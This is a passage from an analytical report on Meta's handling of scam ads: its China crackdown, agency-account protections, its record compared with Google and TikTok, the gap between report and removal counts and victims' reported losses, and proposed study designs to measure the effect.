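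A revenue limit also protects the biggest spenders. Banning one advertiser that spends $10 million uses as much of the limit as banning 1,000 that spend $10,000 each, no matter how certain the team is that the larger advertiser is running scams.

### The crackdown on ads from China

In late 2024, Meta enforced its rules much more strictly against Chinese advertisers. Its staff believed that China was the source of about a quarter of all ads for scams and banned products on its platforms. A special team with stronger enforcement tools than its predecessors cut prohibited ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China. When Meta disbanded the team, it also lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies, and the share rose back to about 16%.

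The rebound strengthens the evidence that the team's work reduced the share, because a coincidental fall would have no particular reason to reverse after the team stopped. But Meta had no comparison group and changed several things at once. It also shelved other measures that had worked in its tests, so the rebound doesn't measure how much the team itself achieved. The figures cover gambling, pornography and other banned content as well as scams. Reuters did not report how many honest advertisers the team blocked, so it is impossible to say whether the crackdown was worth the harm to them.

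The cost to Meta is easier to estimate. Ten percent of the $18.4 billion that Meta earned from China in 2024 would be about $1.8 billion a year, or $900 million in six months. That is nearly seven times the $135 million that the enforcement team was supposed to stay within in early 2025. Other advertisers would have bought some of the space, but Meta would have had to recover about 85% of the lost income from them to stay within that limit.

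In 2023 Meta stopped verifying new Chinese agencies because they were causing so much harm, but it resumed in 2024 to "unlock" revenue. Lazarus reported that Meta reinstated 4,000 smaller agencies. The newly verified agencies brought in ads worth $240 million a year, and Meta found that half of that money came from ads that broke its safety rules. Meta stopped verifying new agencies again in late 2024.

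According to one document, the special team was "asked to pause" after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Stone denied that Zuckerberg had ordered Meta to disband the team. In February 2025 managers decided to permanently accept a higher rate of misconduct from Chinese advertisers and to aim only to keep China's share of global harm steady. Stone said Meta stopped trying to bring the rate down to the level elsewhere so that it could focus on the most serious harms worldwide.

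### Accounts that kept flagged ads running

Most of Meta's advertising from China goes through 11 large agencies, which Meta pays a commission of about 10%. They buy ads for their clients through "agency accounts", which had a protection Meta called "mistake prevention". Meta's software often shut down flagged ads from ordinary accounts immediately, but flagged ads from agency accounts stayed up until a person had reviewed them. That could take days, or might never happen if the reviewers were busy.

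Normally an honest advertiser waits for a reviewer to clear the ad, but under mistake prevention users saw the ad while Meta waited. The fake Starmer ads reached up to 891,834 people in a month, and a similar campaign would reach nearly 90,000 in three days at the same pace. Meta's staff wrote that the extra time let scammers "accomplish their objectives by gaining massive impressions".

When YouTube pauses a suspicious channel, it applies the limits first and reviews the channel afterward. Meta could do the same by holding a flagged ad for a few hours. A short hold harms an honest advertiser far less than a ban, so the blocking rule would allow it at a much lower level of certainty.

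The protection also spread beyond the 11 agencies, because they could share their accounts with smaller agencies, which often resold access to clients unknown to Meta. Propellerfish, a consultancy hired by Meta, reported that buying an account was "trivially easy". One of Meta's official partners advertised an 80% lower chance of suspension than other agents. These accounts also weaken automated scoring, because a new scammer can use an established account with a good record.

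In May 2025 Meta's staff examined 800 advertising accounts that had run $28 million worth of prohibited ads in a month. More than 75% of the spending came from accounts with partner protections. The enforcement team proposed closing only the accounts that human reviewers had found to be running overwhelmingly banned ads. These accounted for $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total. Even for these accounts, the team wanted to check that colleagues responsible for ad growth did not object. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the numbers were not final and that the company had removed many dozens of accounts.

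Jeff Horwitz also tested these accounts with the get-rich-quick ads he submitted in November 2025. He set up a flimsy website and Facebook pages for an invented cryptocurrency business, then approached three resellers: Bluefocus in Vietnam, Green Orange in Hong Kong and Uproas in Estonia. Meta's public directory listed the first two as "Badged Partners". Horwitz gave his real name and told all three that he wanted to run banned ads. None refused, and each had an ad account ready within hours for a signup fee of $30 or less plus a commission.

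The ads mentioned a weekly return of 10%, which would compound to more than 14,000% a year. They started running within 20 minutes and stayed up for a week. More than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil saw them, and over three dozen got in touch. Horwitz had planned to spend about $300, or roughly $8 for each person who replied. Meta's system blocked the ads in Taiwan and Singapore, where the law requires advertiser verification.

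Horwitz had also tried an ordinary account, where Meta's systems immediately shut down flagged ads. This suggests that the later ads ran because they came from agency accounts, but the test was small. The software may have failed to flag the later ads, in which case mistake prevention was not the reason they ran. The ads also contained no celebrity or deepfake, so they did not test Meta's face matching.

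Meta said its rules forbid its Chinese partners from working with foreign resellers. It deleted the partner directory and began a review of the programme. Meta said it had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners over the previous 18 months, usually before anyone saw them. It also told Lazarus that, before anyone reported them, it had found and disabled more than 99% of the resellers' accounts that broke its fraud rules. This percentage covers only accounts that Meta eventually caught, so it doesn't show how many it missed.

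### How Google and TikTok compare

Google dealt with deepfake celebrity ads mainly by suspending accounts. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Google's March 2024 rule bans ads that get people to part with money or information by impersonating a public figure or falsely implying an endorsement. Google had more than 100 people working on countermeasures. During 2024 it permanently suspended over 700,000 advertiser accounts for such scams, and Rodriguez says that reports of them fell by 90%.

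Google's 90% fall in reports is far larger than the 22% fall that Meta reported for celebrity-bait ads in early 2025, although the companies measured different periods and Meta's figure was a rate per ad impression. Google did not publish the number of reports or say how many suspensions were mistaken. Even if 95% of the suspensions had been correct, 35,000 of the 700,000 suspended accounts would have belonged to honest advertisers.

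Google suspended 12.7 million advertiser accounts in 2023 and 39.2 million in 2024, for all kinds of violation. Suspensions fell by 36% to 24.9 million in 2025, while the number of ads Google blocked or removed rose by 63% to 8.3 billion, according to EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers*. This shift from suspending accounts to blocking single ads fits the blocking rule, because wrongly blocking an ad harms an honest advertiser much less than wrongly suspending the account, and so requires less certainty.

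Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* says incorrect suspensions fell by 80% in 2025. Google also suspended fewer accounts that year, so if the 80% refers to the number of mistakes, the share of suspensions that were wrong fell by about 69%. Google gave no starting figure, so the remaining share could be small or large. It still suspended four million accounts for scam-linked activity in 2025, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes without giving up large-scale enforcement.

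The report also says Google stopped more than 99% of the 8.3 billion ads before anyone saw them. Like Meta's 99%, this figure excludes ads Google never caught. The remaining share, just under 1%, could be nearly 83 million ads that ran before Google removed them.

Some evidence from outside Google supports its claim to be stricter than Meta. In April 2025, Meta's own staff reviewed online forums where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google, but did not explain why. Propellerfish found that Google required thorough identity checks from Chinese advertisers, while would-be abusers considered Meta's enforcement inconsistent.

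Less is known about TikTok. Propellerfish called it "stricter" than Meta in the Chinese market, but in the consumer groups' European test, TikTok removed only 21% of the ads they reported, compared with 60% for Google. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Propellerfish looked at how hard it was to get a banned ad onto the platform, while the consumer groups looked at how platforms responded to complaints about ads already running.

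TikTok's 2023 ban on synthetic endorsements by public figures may also let it act with less evidence of fraud than Meta needs. If a reviewer is 95% sure that a video of a prime minister is fake but only 60% sure that the trading site behind it is fraudulent, TikTok's rule would justify removing the ad, while Meta's 95% threshold would let the advertiser keep running ads.

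## Whether fewer reports and more removals mean smaller losses

Blocking more suspected scammers is worth the harm to honest advertisers only if victims lose less money as a result. Platforms and their critics measure success differently. When the European Commission cited billions of scam ad impressions in its preliminary findings, Meta replied that it had removed 159 million ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the last year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Both statements can be true, because the Commission counted how often people saw the ads and Meta counted what it took down, but neither figure shows how much money people lost.

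### Why the measures can move apart

A platform removes more scams when it gets better at finding them, but also when scammers submit more. Suppose scammers submit 1,000 scam ads one year and the platform removes 700. The next year they submit 2,000 and it removes 1,500. Removals have more than doubled and the share caught has risen from 70% to 75%, yet 500 scam ads get through instead of 300.

Removal counts also don't measure how many people saw the ads before they were removed. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian disinformation analysis centre, reports illegal content to Meta as a "trusted flagger", a status under the EU's Digital Services Act. It estimates that its reports led Meta to remove about 5.9 million ads in 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026). The ads, which included promotions for illegal gambling, had a combined reach of about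 2.34 billion, or roughly 400 people per ad, with some people counted more than once.

Users can report a scam only if they recognise it. If a million people see a crude deepfake, 1,000 might report it and ten might pay. If a more convincing one reached as many people, 400 might report it and 20 might pay, so reports would fall by 60% while the number of victims doubled. Reports can also fall because people give up or can't find the right form. The Commission found Meta's reporting tools inadequate.

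The number of scam ads shown is closer to the harm, but two other quantities matter as much:

losses = impressions × conversion rate × average loss per victim

If a platform halves the impressions of scam ads but the remaining ads are twice as persuasive, losses stay the same. This could happen with penalty bids, which probably drive out the least profitable scams first.

Meta publishes prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people view breaks its rules, for some kinds of harmful content. The headline figures in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of 2026 include prevalence for nudity and violence, but not for scams. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was beginning to share data on fraud and would provide more. The best available estimate of scam ads shown is still the leaked one of 15 billion a day from December 2024, and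 Reuters gave no later figure for comparison.

### Meta's reports and removals

Meta's main evidence of progress is a fall in user reports of scam ads. In November 2025, Andy Stone said these reports had fallen 58% over the previous 18 months. A month later, Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) gave a fall of more than 50% in 15 months, and at the end of December Stone said 50% in a year. Meta did not publish the number of reports behind any of these percentages.

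Reports of all scam ads fell by 58% over 18 months, or about 25% every six months at a steady pace. Reports of celebrity-bait ads fell by 22% in the first half of 2025, while Meta was extending face matching to more countries. On this rough comparison, reports of the scams that face matching targets fell no faster than reports of all scam ads. The comparison is rough because the 22% is a fall in reports per ad impression, while the 58% may be a fall in the total number of reports.

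The removal total rose from 134 million ads in early November 2025 to 159 million by the end of the year. Meta says it took down 92% of them before anyone reported them, so people reported almost 13 million first. The total probably includes some honest ads. In the first half of 2026, Meta's "enforcement precision" on Facebook was about 91%, so about 9% of its actions were mistakes. That figure covers content in general, but the same error rate among the 159 million ads would mean about 14 million wrongful removals.

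Meta's account totals are hard to compare because the definitions change. It reported disrupting nearly 12 million accounts in the first half of 2025, but for the whole year it reported 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East. In September 2026 Meta announced action against another 3.7 million scammers' accounts with help from Singapore's police, according to AFP's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026).

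Many of those scammers have probably carried on elsewhere. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) acknowledges that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them" and describes scam operations appearing in new countries after a sustained crackdown on compounds in South-East Asia.

### How Meta cleaned up the searches in Japan

In 2024 Japanese officials were angry about ads for investment fraud and fake celebrity endorsements made with AI, and they searched Meta's ad library to check the company's progress. Meta's staff saw these searches as a "simple test" of how well the company tackled scams, according to documents in the story that Carrier Management republished.

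The staff ran the same searches and deleted the suspect ads that came up, leaving almost nothing to find. The documents describe the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". They also refer to managing the "prevalence perception" of scams, which is different from their actual prevalence.

Stone defended the deletions by arguing that when fewer scam ads appear in the library, "there are fewer scam ads on the platform." That is true of the ads Meta deleted, but it doesn't make the searches a fair sample of all scam ads. Suppose Japan had 10,000 scam ads and the officials' searches returned 500 of them. Deleting those 500 would cut the number found by the searches by 100%, but the total by 5%.

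Takayuki Kobayashi, a prominent legislator in Japan's ruling party, told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were "already decreasing". Meta's staff cited the interview as a sign of success.

Meta also changed the library itself. Searches now show active ads by default, which leaves out those Meta has already blocked. Meta's systems also recheck every ad that a new search returns against its rules. This protects users, but it means that anyone who counts scams by searching also helps remove them from those search results. Repeating the search could find fewer scams even if just as many remained under other keywords.

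Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the search cleaning "regulatory theater". Meta added the practice to its plans for dealing with regulators in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand, so counts based on library searches in those places may be too low as well.

### What victims report losing

While Meta was receiving fewer reports, victims were reporting larger losses to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects fraud complaints from the public. According to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), reported losses to scams that began on social media rose every year from $261 million in 2020 to $2.1 billion in 2025.

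The FBI's totals cover all internet crime. The total for 2024 was 33% higher than for 2023, according to Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025), and it rose again in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*. Financial Planning Today's *Crooks steal £1.3bn through payment fraud* gives the British banks' figures, which UK Finance collected. The British amounts for 2024 in the table are calculated from the percentage changes.

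| Reported losses | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, scams that began on social media | $1.9 billion | $2.1 billion | +11% |
| US, all internet crime | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | +26% |
| UK, all scams paid by bank transfer | about £484 million | £576 million | +19% |
| UK, investment scams paid by bank transfer | about £158 million | £222 million | +40% |

These figures don't disprove Meta's claims. Meta counts reports about ads on its own services, while the FTC's total also includes romance scams, private messages and other companies' platforms. Meta estimated in December 2024 that its users faced 22 billion scam attempts a day outside paid ads, more than the 15 billion scam ads. Even a large fall in scam ads could therefore be hard to see in the totals. But the FTC attributes about 70% of the reported losses to scams that began on Meta's services. In 2025 people reported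 losing $794 million to scams that began on Facebook, $425 million on WhatsApp and $234 million on Instagram, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026).

The slower growth in the FTC's figure for 2025 may not be real either, because the agency collected no reports during that autumn's government shutdown, which lasted about six weeks. If none of the victims from those weeks reported their losses later, the full-year figure would have been about $2.4 billion, a rise of about 25%, similar to the previous year's.

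Most fraud is missing from these statistics. The FTC cites 2021 research that found only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. If that share rose to 6%, reported losses would grow by 25% even if scammers stole no more. Fewer complaints also don't necessarily mean smaller losses. In 2024 the FBI received about 20,000 fewer complaints than in 2023, but reported losses rose by a third.

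Cases and losses also diverged in Singapore for scams in which the scammer posed as a government official. In the first half of 2025, cases grew much faster than losses, so the average loss per case fell by more than a third.

British police put losses to investment fraud at £2.4 million a day in 2025, or about £876 million for the year, according to Report Fraud's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025*. That is four times the banks' figure of £222 million. The banks count only scams in which the victim made a bank transfer, which probably explains much of the gap.

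Frontier Economics measured bank transfer scams differently from the banks, which may explain why the 21% fall it found also seems to conflict with their figures. Frontier started from 2023, not 2024, and its cut-off for late reports removed many investment scams, the category that grew fastest in the banks' figures.

Refunds can also reduce victims' losses, even when scammers take just as much money or more. British banks refunded £173 million under the rules in 2025, according to Computer Weekly. If refunds had doubled while scammers stole the same amount, victims would have lost less, but platforms should get no credit for that because the banks paid the refunds.

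### Meta's share of British scams

Meta's products were involved in 54% of UK payment scam cases in 2023 but accounted for 18% of the money lost, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Unmasking how fraudsters target UK consumers in the digital age* (2024). The 54% figure is widely but incorrectly repeated as a share of losses, including by Reuters in stories reproduced by the Pulitzer Prizes.

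| How the scam began | Cases | Money lost | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's platforms | 119,338 (54%) | £62.7 million (18%) | £525 |
| Phone calls and texts | 26,975 (12%) | £107.2 million (31%) | £3,975 |
| Email | 3,955 (2%) | £35.0 million (10%) | £8,850 |

Many of the cases on Meta's platforms were purchase scams, in which people paid small sums for goods that never arrived. Removing a large number of these scams could greatly reduce the number of victims without much effect on total losses. Investment scams made up only 6% of all cases but 24% of the money lost.

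The 18% may also be too low for deepfake scams. The 14 largest banking groups supplied the data based on what victims told them. The regulator warns that victims may not remember where a scam began, or may name a later contact instead. Someone who clicked on a fake celebrity ad and then spent a month on the phone with a "broker" could tell the bank that the scam began with a call. Banks attributed 23% of investment scam losses to phone calls and texts, and 14% to Meta's platforms. If a quarter of the phone and text losses had begun with an ad on Facebook or Instagram, Meta's share would rise to about 20%.

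### How the statistics treat deepfakes

The FBI began labeling complaints that involve AI in its 2025 figures. It labeled 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, an average of about $40,000 each. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of those losses, about 7% of the $8.6 billion that victims lost to investment fraud. The label covers AI in general, not only video of famous people, and depends on victims noticing the AI and mentioning it, which they are less likely to do when the deepfake is better.

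Neither deepfakes nor celebrity impersonation is among the ten costliest crime types in the FBI's list. The FTC's analysis sorts losses by type of scam and platform, but has no category for either. Britain's police mention social media ads showing well-known people in their account of investment fraud, but give no separate figure for them. The British payments regulator has a category that includes celebrities, "Impersonation – other", but it also covers scammers posing as the victim's family or friends. A scam in which a fake Martin Lewis recommends a trading site might be classed as an investment scam instead.

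Singapore's figures for scammers who pose as government officials are the closest match, since Meta's face matching there covers a list of real office holders. But the figures also include phone and text scams, and don't show how many scams used video.

### What a study would need

Some researchers have already linked anti-fraud measures at the payment stage to data on fraud. Alipay could count frauds in its trial of warnings because it handled the payments, and Frontier had data from the banks. This is harder for a measure on a platform, because the platform has data on the ad while the bank has data on the loss. Three designs could combine the two sets of data.

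| Design | Data needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare countries where face matching began at different times | Monthly losses to celebrity-bait scams in each country, from well before the start; start dates and lists of enrolled people | Banks, police and regulators; Meta |
| Apply a lower blocking threshold to a random group | Fraud scores, group assignments and impressions; losses among people in each group | Meta; banks |
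| Match ad clicks with bank fraud reports | Clicks, scores and removal times; date and amount of each loss, landing page and victim's contact details | Meta; banks |

### Comparing countries by start date

Meta began testing face matching in October 2024, launched it in Britain and the EU in March 2025, and was first ordered to strengthen it that September, in Singapore. Researchers could compare the change in losses in a country where Meta had just introduced it with the change over the same months in a country where it had not. Suppose losses rose by 10% in the first country and by 30% in the second. If losses would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both, face matching cut them by about 15%, because 110 is about 15% less than 130.

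Britain's scam losses could have changed in 2025 even if Meta had done nothing. British banks had to start refunding most scam victims in October 2024, five months before face matching arrived. The new rules changed the banks' fraud controls and gave victims a stronger reason to report. Soon afterwards, NatWest noticed scammers moving from large thefts to a greater number of small ones, according to Finextra's *PSR calls for data sharing between banks and technology platforms*.

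Meta's choice of countries could also bias the study. A plan presented to Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024 would concentrate the company's work against scams on countries where it expected regulators to act soon. Those governments were probably also putting pressure on banks and telephone companies, and the effects of that pressure could be mistaken for the effects of Meta's work.

A study comparing countries would overstate the benefit of face matching if scammers moved to the comparison country. Imagine two countries that each lose $100 million a year. Face matching cuts losses in one to $80 million, but scammers make up half the difference in the other, where losses rise to $110 million. A study that treated the second country as unaffected would estimate a saving of $30 million, three times the real saving of $10 million. Researchers could reduce this error by choosing comparison countries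 that the same scammers rarely target, perhaps because of language, and by checking whether total losses across all countries fell.

The study would also have to allow for late reports. Victims of investment scams may take as long as 18 months to report them, so many losses from ads in spring 2025 would not have been reported until autumn 2026.

### A lower threshold for a random group

Meta could avoid most of these problems with an experiment. It would take suspect ads that its software scores below the 95% needed for a ban, say between 50% and 95%, and randomly choose half to hold until the advertisers proved their identity. It would treat the other half as it does now. Because the choice would be random, the two groups should otherwise be alike.

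Meta already knowingly lets likely scams run in both groups, and the experiment would protect some people sooner. This weakens the ethical objection to letting them run in the second group.

When Meta holds one scam ad, another suspect ad from the comparison group may win the auction for that space. A scammer with several accounts could also shift spending from a held ad to one that still runs. Both would raise losses in the comparison group and exaggerate the benefit of holding ads. Meta could instead divide its users at random and show one group no ads that score above 50% until the advertisers pass the check. Friends and relatives in different groups might still send each other the links, but this would affect far fewer people.

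The experiment would have to be large because few users lose money in any given year. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of users needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of users who fall victim under the current threshold and the lower one. If one in 10,000 users loses money to these scams in a year and the lower threshold prevents a fifth of the cases, each group needs about 3.5 million users. If the researchers heard about only 4.8% of victims, each group would need about 74 million. That is still feasible for a company with billions of users. Measuring the amount lost would require more users, because a few very large losses can outweigh thousands of small ones, as they did in the study of giveaway streams.

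Meta has run similar experiments, but they did not measure financial losses. Its tests of penalty bids measured user reports and revenue, and its tests of advertiser verification in Taiwan and Singapore measured scam ads. Taiwan's reported falls of 96% and 94% are also falls in the number of ads. Meta would need data from banks to learn whether people lost less money.

### Matching ads with bank reports

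British banks help Meta find scammers' accounts through a programme that expanded to more banks after a pilot, according to Vixio's *UK Payment Regulator's APP Fraud Investigation*. The information they share could show which ads cost people money.

When a customer reports a scam, the bank would record the landing page, the date, the amount and the customer's phone number or email address. An independent body would have the bank and Meta convert these contact details into codes using the same secret key. It could then find people who appeared in both sets of records without giving either company the other's customer list. For each match, Meta would supply the suspect ads the person had clicked on, each ad's fraud score at the time and how long it had been running.

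Suppose researchers matched victims who had lost £15 million to the ads they had clicked, and £6 million of the losses followed clicks on ads that Meta had scored between 50% and 95%. A 50% threshold could then have prevented at most £6 million. Similar calculations could show how much money earlier removal would have saved. Because the method relies on recorded clicks, it would also link a loss to an ad when the victim remembers the phone call but not the ad.

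The result would be an upper limit because some victims would have clicked on another scam ad if the first had been removed. Meta's ad system shows more scam ads to people who click on them, so many victims will have clicked on several, and researchers might not be able to tell which one led to the loss. Call centres can also phone people long after they fill in a form, using a company name that never appeared on the landing page. The result would also leave out victims who don't tell their bank, and they may differ from those who do.

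Liu and colleagues did a version of this for giveaway scams without any bank's help, because blockchain transactions are public. They did not test whether a platform's response reduced the losses.

For ordinary bank transfers, someone would have to get both the banks and the platforms to take part in a study. The Payment Systems Regulator used its legal powers to obtain the 2023 data from the 14 banking groups, and planned to consult on better data collection. The European Commission wants Meta and the banks to exchange warnings, which would create some of the connections such a study needs. Customers may reasonably object to their bank telling Meta that they have been defrauded, so the independent body should match the records and give each company only totals.
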